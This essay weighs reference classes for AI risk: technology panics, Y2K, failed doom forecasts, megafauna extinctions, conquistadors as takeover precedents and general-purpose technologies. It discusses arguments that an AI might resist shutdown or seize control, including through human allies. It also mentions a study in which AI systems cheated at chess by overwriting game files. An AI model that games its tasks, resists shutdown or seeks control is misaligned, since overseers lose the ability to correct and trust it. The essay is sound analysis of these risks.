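New evidence can push people's estimates further apart. The essay describes a hypothetical model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone who worries about control sees capabilities growing faster than safeguards and raises their estimate of the risk. Someone else sees a warning that will prompt regulators to act, and lowers theirs. People may also disagree about what they are estimating. Extinction alone is much easier to define than existential catastrophe, which can include a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No finite simulation of the future can confirm that such a loss is permanent, because recovery might still come later, so two careful people may end up calculating the probability of different events.

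The essay applies all this to hopes of utopia as well as fears of doom, so it favours neither camp. But its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting opinions unchanged is too strong. Suppose one theory gives AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity each year and another gives it a 0.1% chance. After ten safe years, the odds in favour of the more alarming theory fall to about a third of what they were, and after a thousand they are close to zero. The likelihood ratio stays near 1 only if the alarming theory predicts no disaster until AI passes some threshold, such as being able to defeat any human attempt to stop it. Many pessimists hold a theory of that kind, so they too would expect ten safe years below the threshold.

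## Past technology panics and failed predictions of doom

AI optimists most often cite earlier fears of new technology as their reference class. They argue that people have feared one invention after another and were mostly wrong, so people who fear AI are probably wrong too. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI will save the world*, wrote that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalled that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary published in November 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents history as a reassuring guide to AI.

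Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and an optimist, has likened the fear of AI doom to the past fear of coffee. Kings once worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, but coffee now seems harmless.

A single mistaken fear proves almost nothing, since everyone knows some fears are mistaken. The argument from past panics is much stronger as a claim about how fears arise. If people fear nearly every new technology, and clever people supply plausible reasons each time, then we should expect a plausible alarm about AI whether or not AI is dangerous. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay that takes the risk seriously, accepts that this reasoning would be sound if the history supported it.

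If people panic over 90% of harmless technologies and 95% of dangerous ones, then by Bayes's rule a panic multiplies the odds of danger by 95/90, or about 1.06. The panic is then nearly no evidence of danger, and the odds stay roughly where they were before it. The argument gives no estimate of those earlier odds. Andreessen himself conceded that many new technologies have had bad results. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he added that a panic may inflate "a legitimate concern".

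### Research on technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), gives good support for the first half of the argument. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben found similar worries about writing in ancient Greece, novels in the eighteenth century, and later television and social media.

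Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory from the last technology to build on. A newer technology then arrives before they can guide policy, and people start worrying about that instead.

This makes it plausible that novelty alone can cause alarm, but it is weaker evidence that the alarms were false. In Orben's account, a panic usually ends because people turn to something else, perhaps without learning whether the old technology did any harm. Researchers did test some of the fears, and one large British study in 1961 found that television had not made children more aggressive. Orben also chose technologies that had caused a panic, so the history cannot show what share of all technologies do. The fears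 were mostly about children's health and behaviour, and none was about human extinction.

### Local harm, social upheaval and the death of everyone

The optimists' list mixes fears of local harm, such as injuries to passengers, with fears of social upheaval, such as mass unemployment. It also includes a few predictions that everyone would die, which are the only ones that resemble what AI pessimists claim.

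There is no sign that anyone credible expected trains or electricity to end the world, though optimists sometimes say that people did. Some Victorian doctors feared a more local harm, wrongly believing that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain and could turn a quiet passenger violent. Railway by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate carriage.

New Yorkers who feared electricity had better grounds. Overhead wires killed several people in the 1880s, including a lineman, John Feeks, who died on what should have been a low-voltage telegraph line. The public demanded that the companies bury the wires. Thomas Edison added to the alarm for commercial reasons, campaigning against the alternating current that his rival George Westinghouse sold. People also feared accidents at nuclear power stations, and serious ones happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima, though the public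 may well have overrated the danger.

Fears of social upheaval came true more often than the optimists' list suggests. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses. Wladawsky-Berger suggests that job losses from AI may be on the scale of the movement of workers out of farming in the early twentieth century and out of manufacturing more recently. Both of the precedents he offers are upheavals that happened.

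Whether such fears were "wrong" depends on what one counts.

| Past fear | Did the feared thing happen? | Did the technology do more harm than good? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will take textile workers' jobs | Yes | No |
| Coffee houses will breed revolution | Yes, to some extent | No |
| Writing will weaken people's memories | Yes, for long poems at least | No |
| Overhead electric wires will kill people | Yes | No |
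| Rail travel will drive passengers mad | No | No |
| A particle collider will make a black hole that swallows the Earth | No | No |

Four of these six fears came true by the first test, but none was justified by the second. The six are illustrations, so neither figure is a base rate. Most people today would give the answers in the last column, though a weaver who had lost his livelihood might have disagreed.

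Optimists usually apply the second test, which is reasonable for looms because cheap cloth can make up for lost jobs. It doesn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits, so the first test is a better guide to whether people can foresee such dangers. The first test still partly supports the optimists, because many people who foresaw a real change greatly exaggerated the harm. Coffee houses, for example, contributed to some revolutions, but society survived them.

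### A count of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the most systematic attempt to score past warnings, examined 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had called false alarms or over-regulation. It counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

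Only four cases qualified:

- the US government's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted, for fear of a crop disease that did not return
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food

Hansen and Tickner found that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, including acid rain. The science was still unsettled in another third.

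This does not mean that 84 of the 88 warnings were right. Coffee is also on the list, as a suspected cause of pancreatic cancer. Hansen and Tickner classed that warning and the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as "unregulated alarms", because no government had restricted coffee or the vaccine. An optimist could fairly call both warnings false alarms.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a different objection to an earlier version of the study, arguing that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a reported statistical association as a cause. That might explain why the study found so few false positives.

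The objection weakens the finding that a third of the risks were real, but the choice of cases strengthens it, because Hansen and Tickner took most of them from a few works written to expose needless scares. If even a fair number of those scares involved real risks, the usual lists of panics are unreliable as they stand. The study does not show what share of all warnings are false, though, because it left out undisputed warnings.

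A base rate also misled people in the swine flu case. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Experts believed that no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, which amounts to a base rate of 100%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The government instead set out to vaccinate all 200 million Americans and reached 40 million. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

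### Warnings that proved right, and dangers people ignored

One can counter the example of coffee with tobacco or leaded petrol, which people feared too little and which killed or poisoned a great many. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001, collects such cases. Doctors reported injuries from radiation as early as 1896, and a clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898. Scientists warned in 1974 about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. A later volume has a chapter on lead in petrol.

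This list is as selective as the optimists' list. According to Hansen and Tickner, every case in the first volume was a warning that people had failed to act on. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples of false alarms, but received no suitable ones.

Critics of the coffee argument say that a base rate needs both lists, as well as the technologies that worried nobody. The table below shows why, using invented numbers for 300 imaginary technologies.

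| Invented numbers | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed | Share with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread alarm | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Little alarm | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Coffee is one of the 80 false alarms. An accurate description of all 80 would still leave out most of what matters. In this table 80% of alarms are false, yet a technology that causes alarm is four times as likely to do serious harm as one that doesn't. If there were 320 correct alarms instead of 20, an optimist could still quote the same 80 false ones, but four alarms in five would be correct. Tobacco and leaded petrol belong with the 10, and a pessimist who mentions only those makes the same mistake as an optimist who mentions only false alarms.

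If people panicked at random, as the best version of the optimists' argument implies, about 10% of the technologies in each row would do serious harm, because 30 of the 300 do. Alarm would not be evidence either way, but a new technology would still have a 10% chance of doing serious harm. To conclude that AI is probably safe, an optimist needs evidence that harmful technologies are rare, which a list of panics cannot provide.

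Nobody seems to have filled in such a table with real cases. The largest cell, harmless inventions that nobody feared, would be the hardest to fill because people seldom write histories of them.

### Y2K and warnings that people act on

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. The Y2K bug is the usual example. Early programmers saved memory by storing the year as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts in the late 1990s ranged from faults in payroll software to the collapse of civilisation, but very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

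*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion and judged it necessary. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts worldwide spending at around $300 billion. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the spending to fire insurance. Guenier blamed the media for the stories about falling aircraft and thought the real danger had been date errors across many business systems. Many of those errors did occur, but the repairs had kept them small.

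In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004), who had been a sceptic before 2000, argued that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither had serious failures. Some people explained this by saying those countries depended less on computers. Quiggin thought that absurd for Italy, and pointed out that countries with older machines should have had more trouble.

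He also thought the answer was visible before the date arrived. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied that about twice as many would follow. But nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so the same ratio implied that none would fail later. This is good evidence about systems that nobody had yet repaired, but defenders of the spending would also have predicted a quiet 1999 for the repaired ones.

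The Senate committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries which started late had copied the leaders' methods and worked much faster than anyone thought possible. Many had set their computers' clocks back. The committee noted that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. One of the main fears had already faded by then. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but after tests a year later the estimate was 0.001%.

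The Y2K repairs very probably prevented many ordinary faults, but Italy's experience makes it hard to believe that they prevented a collapse. So the people who warned of widespread software errors were right, though those who predicted the end of civilisation were not. Quiggin later observed in *Y2K* that programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that worked, while most of the public remembers another panic.

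Suppose that precautions prevented the harm in 20 of the 80 apparent false alarms in the invented table. Then 40 of the 100 alarms, rather than 20, were about a real danger. But such corrections need evidence, because anyone whose prediction fails can credit the precautions. Quiggin noted that officials knew in advance that those who called for repairs could take credit for a quiet new year, while those who opposed them risked the blame for any breakdown. Italy provided a rough test of the claim. A warning about human extinction can't be tested this way, because there is no second world where people ignored it.

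### Predictions of the end of civilisation

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, offers a better reference class than coffee and trains. He lists respected people who wrongly predicted the end of civilisation. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, the novelist H. G. Wells thought the end of life as people knew it was close and unavoidable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks AI is simply the latest thing such people worry about.

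These examples are less reassuring than they seem. The next war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilisation, the weapons were dangerous, and people who said so may have helped bring about the restraint.

Mueller complains that today's alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau. Those who give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade can say afterwards that they were "90 percent right". A decade without extinction would indeed be weak evidence against them, favoring a forecast of 0.1% over theirs by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9). But the same is true of any 10% forecast, including a sound one. Morgenthau was nearly certain of his forecast, so its failure is a much better reason to doubt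 people who are sure that AI will kill everyone than to doubt people who think it might.

*On AI Doom* reviews modern fears of extinction or collapse one at a time. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them the next year under safety rules. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole, but physicists had already checked and found no danger. The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons have caused the same lasting fear among experts as AI has. A class with one member can't support a low base rate, especially when that member, nuclear weapons, has had several near misses.

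### Why no survivor can record a correct prediction

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. For the extinction predictions in his reference class, taw's 0% success rate was therefore guaranteed.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each faced fifty dangers in turn, and each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, about five planets would survive, because 0.9 to the fiftieth power is about 0.5%. Historians on those five would find that people had predicted extinction fifty times and been wrong every time. Historians on all 1,000 planets would have found the same thing if the dangers had been imaginary, so historians cannot tell from the record alone whether the dangers their planet survived were real.

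Some people think our survival is still some evidence that past dangers were small. Their reasoning follows a well-known philosophical example in which a prisoner survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Even on this view, surviving a particle collider is very little evidence about the danger of AI, because the two would have to kill people in quite different ways.

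The selection effect removes some evidence of safety without adding any evidence of danger. It applies only to extinction or something very close to it. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, some of whom would remember who had predicted it. So failed forecasts of global collapse from Y2K or mass famine from overpopulation count fully against the people who made them. Near misses, such as Petrov's false alarm in 1983, also remain in the historical record.

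Survivors can also examine why a prediction failed. Most of the specific predictions of extinction failed for reasons that informed people could see at the time. The Manhattan Project's calculation was available before the first test. Cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions than the collider's for billions of years, both here and on distant dense stars, and those stars still exist, so the collider's physicists did not have to rely on the Earth's survival as evidence. Morgenthau's prediction is an exception, since nobody in 1979 could point to a calculation that ruled out nuclear war.

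Optimists who put AI in the same class as the collider should therefore be able to say what is wrong with the pessimists' reasoning. Many believe they can, but then their case rests on that criticism and gains little from the list of past panics. AI researchers have not reached the agreement physicists had about the collider, as their widely varying answers in the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

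Pessimists have begun to cite a track record of their own. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts critics who kept saying that AI would stop improving with a small group who had made alarming forecasts for ten years and kept being right. His reference class is forecasters rather than technologies, and their record is relevant to whether very capable AI is coming soon, a question on which the critics he describes have done badly. But the forecasts that have come true so far are mostly about what AI can do, and getting those right doesn't make a forecaster reliable on whether AI will kill everyone.

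## Species displaced by more capable rivals

AI pessimists take their best-known reference class from biology. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but the survival of gorillas now depends far more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Pessimists argue that people gained this power over gorillas by being more intelligent, and that machines much more intelligent than people would gain the same power over people.

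Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* credits the name "gorilla problem" to Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell rejects other experts' reasons for not worrying.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a fuller version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and called it the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at these things and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo breaks the argument into steps:

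1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals, and some of those goals will grow in scope.
3. The goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such AIs would take control of humanity's future.

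The history of species mainly supports the claim that more intelligent agents end up in control. It doesn't help much in predicting what goals training will give an AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to a premise, that AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and a conclusion, "That's scary." He likes it as a prompt for intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

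Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, makes the argument by counting cases. In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked for examples of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and the interviewer answered "Zero". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a conference where Hinton gave one example, a baby controlling its mother, and urged companies to give AI "maternal instincts". He told Zhao (2025) the same in December. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years.

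A baby has power over its mother only because evolution made her care about it. This exception matters more than the count because it shows that a weaker party's fate depends on what the stronger one wants as well as on the gap in intelligence. The count also depends on what "control" means. If a crying baby controls its mother, then the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, arguably controls a dog when it makes the dog bite.

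### Counting the losses

A base rate requires data on the whole class of species that faced a more capable rival, not just the gorilla. Ecologists have collected much of this data for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) reviewed the losses of large animals over roughly the last 50,000 years, as modern humans spread across the world. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, including three elephants, four rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) counted 177 mammal species of 10 kg or more that died out, globally or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and calculated the share lost in each of 229 countries and regions.

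Island species often died out too. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* reports that nearly nine in ten mammals unique to Mediterranean islands disappeared around the time hunter-gatherers settled there. New Zealand has lost almost half of its native bird species since people arrived, according to *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals*.

Small mammals on the continents mostly survived. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 351 extinct mammal species of all sizes since the start of the Late Pleistocene, about 129,000 years ago. More than 6,000 mammal species are alive today, so the loss is about 5%. Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, therefore declined to rank the event with the great extinctions of the distant past, the worst of which killed an estimated 90% of species. Mammal species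 are now dying out much faster, at about 43 per century, a rate that would produce another 351 extinctions in 810 years.

| Species counted | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals unique to Mediterranean islands | Extinct | 89% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | Extinct by the year 1000 | 81% |
| Large mammals in Uruguay, the worst-hit country | Extinct there | 78% |
| Native birds of New Zealand | Extinct since people arrived | 40–50% |
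| Large mammals in sub-Saharan Africa | Extinct there | 13% at most |
| All mammals | Extinct in about 129,000 years | about 5% |
| All mammals | Extinct per century at the current rate | about 0.7% |

People weigh more than 10 kg, so a pessimist could defend choosing the large mammals. But size mattered because large animals breed slowly and are worth hunting, and neither reason has an obvious counterpart in a conflict with AI. An optimist might prefer to class humans with widespread, adaptable species. That helps less than one might expect, because many of the extinct animals could live in a range of climates and eat a range of foods, as Svenning and colleagues note.

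Newcomers other than humans have also wiped out species. *Open border ecosystems* quotes a tally that links introduced predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of recent extinctions in those groups. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists alien species of all kinds as one cause of 261 out of 782 animal extinctions.

These figures are shares of extinctions, but a pessimist needs the share of introductions that lead to an extinction. Clout (2010) points out in *Invaders on the Wing* that many introduced species never establish themselves or spread far. If the 142 extinctions had followed from a hypothetical 10,000 introductions, there would have been about one extinction for every 70 introductions.

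Counting only the more capable newcomers would raise the rate, but a forecaster has to decide which newcomers are more capable before seeing which species survived. A rat is not clearly cleverer than a parrot, and anyone who calls the rat more capable because the parrots died out guarantees a rate of 100%. The kind of rivalry also matters, since introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. An AI that crowded people out of land and energy would be more like a competitor. Pessimists can reply that humans have destroyed many species just by clearing land.

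The effects of humans are also hard to separate from those of the animals they bring. Introduced mammals caused over half of New Zealand's bird extinctions. In Australia, even the role of introduced predators is disputed. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (2025) questions much of the evidence against them but acknowledges that the sizes of the lost mammals fit the predation theory.

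Pessimists use the gorilla as their main example of a victim, but it is not extinct, so it counts as a survivor in every row of the table that could include it. The rate is much higher if the outcome is loss of control rather than extinction. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the DNA of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct their past numbers, and found declines in 91% of them. About 47% of living mammals of 10 kg or more are now threatened with extinction.

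Some species are recovering. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s and its beaver population by more than 16,000%, which they attribute to people becoming more tolerant. An optimist can cite the beaver as evidence that a more capable species may look after a weaker one. A pessimist can answer that beavers still have no control over how people treat them. Whether a future like the beaver's would be an existential catastrophe for humanity depends on how much of its potential humanity would permanently lose.

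One figure in this literature counts failures as well as successes. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* covers 1,550 attempts to remove introduced animals from islands, in recent decades mostly rodents, and 88% of them succeeded. This comes close to being a base rate for what happens when a much more intelligent species wants another one gone from a small area, but it doesn't show how often the more intelligent species will want that. Anyone who draws a single probability from the displacement of species, as Zach Freitas-Groff has done, must first choose among figures like these.

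### Whether human expansion is one case or many

Large animals died out at different times in different places. Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's came about 600 years ago. Svenning and colleagues regard these differences in timing as evidence against explanations based on a single event, such as an impact from space, and conclude that modern humans were the main cause everywhere. They also argue that earlier ice ages were as severe as the last one but did not kill off large animals in this way.

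Sandom and colleagues found that the history of human settlement accounts for 64% of the variation in megafauna extinctions between regions, while climate accounts for 20%. Some researchers still dispute the cause in particular places. *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* links losses in eastern Australia to a worsening environment, and notes that nobody has found sites there where people killed or butchered the animals.

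If the question is what humans do to large animals when they reach new land, each landmass is roughly a separate trial. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* stresses how much the Pacific islands differed in their wildlife and in the number of people they could support. But if the question is what happens when a far more intelligent kind of agent appears, all the landmasses together are a single trial, because the newcomers were human each time. They therefore provide very little evidence about the effects of any other newcomer.

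A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a separate trial. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials and nothing else is known, the chance that it will occur next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If Australia, the Americas and seven islands or island groups count as nine trials in which many large animals died out, the formula gives 10/11, or 91%. If they count as one trial, it gives 2/3, or 67%, and most of that comes from the formula's starting assumption of even odds. Both figures are too high, since the nine places are on the list because extinctions happened there.

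Neanderthals may be a closer parallel to humans facing AI than any of the large animals, since they too made tools and lived in groups. They disappeared after modern humans reached Europe, though researchers still debate why, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA. They add another displaced species to the reference class, but the newcomer is again modern humans.

Regional differences may be more useful than the average. Sandom and colleagues found the worst losses where modern humans were the first humans of any kind to arrive. Sub-Saharan Africa, where large mammals had always lived alongside human ancestors, lost the fewest species. An optimist could infer that people will adapt to AI if they live alongside it as it gradually improves. But the African animals had more than a million years to adapt, while AI changes from month to month. Africa's losses may also look small because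 its most vulnerable species had already died out.

According to *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife, early humans had only a moderate effect on the islands they inhabited, and the visible changes came later, with farming, navigation and larger societies. Early humans were probably about as intelligent as their descendants, so intelligence alone does not explain the damage. An AI might also need technology and organisation before it could displace anyone, but unlike early humans, it could start with what people have already built.

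### How far AI resembles a rival species

AI companies design, train and test their systems and can withdraw the ones that behave badly, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and shaped to do work that people want done. If so, domestic animals would be a better reference class than wild rivals, and people have bred dogs for thousands of years without losing control to them.

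Pessimists reply that training rewards behaviour, and an AI that behaves well in training may still have the wrong goals. Rogelberg mentions a 2025 study in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files, so developers had not trained out even fairly crude misconduct. Dogs are also less intelligent than their breeders, so domestication shows that people can shape another species, but not that they could keep control of a more intelligent one.

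AI also did not evolve by competing for food and territory, so it may lack the drives that lead one species to displace another. Hinton has two answers. In one, reported by Lichtenberg, he compares the race between AI companies to the fighting between bands of chimps that, in his view, made people loyal to their own group and cruel to others. He expects the race to produce AIs that are not "nice beings". But it would do so only if companies select for aggression, and their customers mostly want AI that does as it is told. Competition could therefore favour docile systems, at least to the extent that buyers can tell which systems are docile.

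His other answer, which does not depend on evolution, is that a smart AI with almost any goal will work out that it can achieve more if it stays running and gains control, so it will try to do both. This is the better argument, but it assumes the AI is an agent with lasting goals, which facts about gorillas or mammoths cannot establish.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Hinton's talk of "beings", writing that language models are "interactive fiction", trained to predict the words of real beings. That is a fair reason not to call AI a species, but it does not show that AI is safe, because a system with no inner life could still resist attempts to shut it down.

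AI also depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres that people run, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction before machines can maintain and replace the equipment themselves. But people could still lose control to an AI that depends on them. People depend on cattle for food, yet cattle have no control over how they are kept, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct.

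### Barnett's case against analogies

Barnett listed ten comparisons people had used for AI, including an alien species, an octopus and an engineered virus. He argued that such comparisons make the speaker seem to have a detailed model of how AI will behave when the speaker has none. He also thought that people choose them for the feeling they produce. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows how an AI could end up with goals its makers did not intend, but he thought the comparison gave no reason to believe this was likely.

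Barnett made the same complaint about evolution. Pessimists observe that evolution selected human ancestors for spreading their genes, yet humans do not consciously aim to do that. From this, pessimists infer that trained AIs may not aim at what their trainers rewarded. Barnett asked why pessimists do not compare training to a person's learning within one lifetime.

In a footnote he conceded that past cases can support a base rate if someone searches for every relevant example, including those that weaken their argument. The extinction counts come fairly close to this standard, because the ecologists who made them were not arguing about AI. People who quote only the 81% do not meet it.

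David Manheim replied that Barnett had not offered anything better. He said that the AI systems in question do not exist yet, and that Barnett's "straightforward extrapolation of current trends" also relied on intuition and metaphor. He thought an explicit analogy at least makes the argument clear. Chris Leong argued that most people need something concrete, and proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which fits better. He defended the chimpanzee analogy as a warning to people who assume that an AI raised kindly, like a child, will turn out moral. Barnett answered that appearances can deceive, but he saw no strong reason to think they do here.

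Barnett is right that a vivid example does not make an outcome likely. Manheim's point is also fair, since Barnett gave no detailed model of his own in the essay. Leong's proposal would improve most games of reference class tennis because each side would have to defend its choice. Comparing the chimpanzee with the retriever soon raises the question of how well training controls an AI's goals, which researchers can study directly.

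### Conquest of one human society by another

A narrower version of the argument uses conquests within the human species. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) responds to people who think a would-be conqueror of the world needs more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro led small Spanish forces that overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized the main trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a tiny and distant country. Kokotajlo notes that Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and his enemies usually outnumbered them.

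The two sides in these wars were equally intelligent, so the cases test other advantages. Kokotajlo credits technology and strategy. The conquerors also recruited local people who had their own reasons to fight, and native allies made up nearly all of Cortés's army. An AI might similarly gain power by working through humans. Critics attribute much of the Spanish success to European diseases, which killed a large part of the American population. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso.

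Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion.

As with the gorilla, it matters what happened to the losing side. The Aztecs and Incas lost control of their societies and died in enormous numbers, but millions of their descendants are alive today. Afonso took ports but left most people in India under their own rulers. All three commanders also arrived intending to conquer, so their success cannot show whether an AI would try to conquer.

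Kokotajlo picked three expeditions that succeeded. The Spaniard Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them got back to Spanish territory. A base rate for small invading forces would have to include his expedition.

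## Past general-purpose technologies and past jumps in economic growth

Economists more often group AI with technologies that people made, owned and used, such as steam power, electricity and computing, than with rivals that had their own aims, like those gorillas and Aztecs faced. These three are general-purpose technologies, meaning that each changed most of the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) list three features of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions, and it keeps improving. They say AI appears to have all three.

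### Steam, electricity and computing

The usual lesson from this class is that large effects take a long time, and the usual example is the electric factory. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Factories at the time had one large engine that drove every machine through belts, and owners who only replaced that engine with a big electric motor gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) cited the economic historian Paul David's finding that this change gained momentum only after 1914–17, more than thirty years after Edison's station opened.

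David's article appeared in 1990, when people were puzzled that computers were everywhere but productivity was growing slowly. He argued that businesses have to learn how to use a new technology before it raises productivity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, productivity growth may even seem to suffer at first, because companies are spending money on changes that do not yet raise output.

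The delay has varied between technologies. The IMF (2025) describes the gains from computing and communications as larger and faster than steam's early gains, and infers that society has become better at exploiting new technology. A forecaster who uses this reference class could therefore expect AI to spread at the average speed of its predecessors, or extend the trend and expect it to spread faster than any of them.

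In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a general-purpose technology. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They conclude from the comparison that AI will take decades to transform the economy, that the future will be continuous with the past, and that AI will remain a tool people can control. They also reject numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI.

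Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. Early users try the products, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the later stages in proportion.

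Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the long process from invention to deployment gives governments and companies many chances to intervene. They also argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

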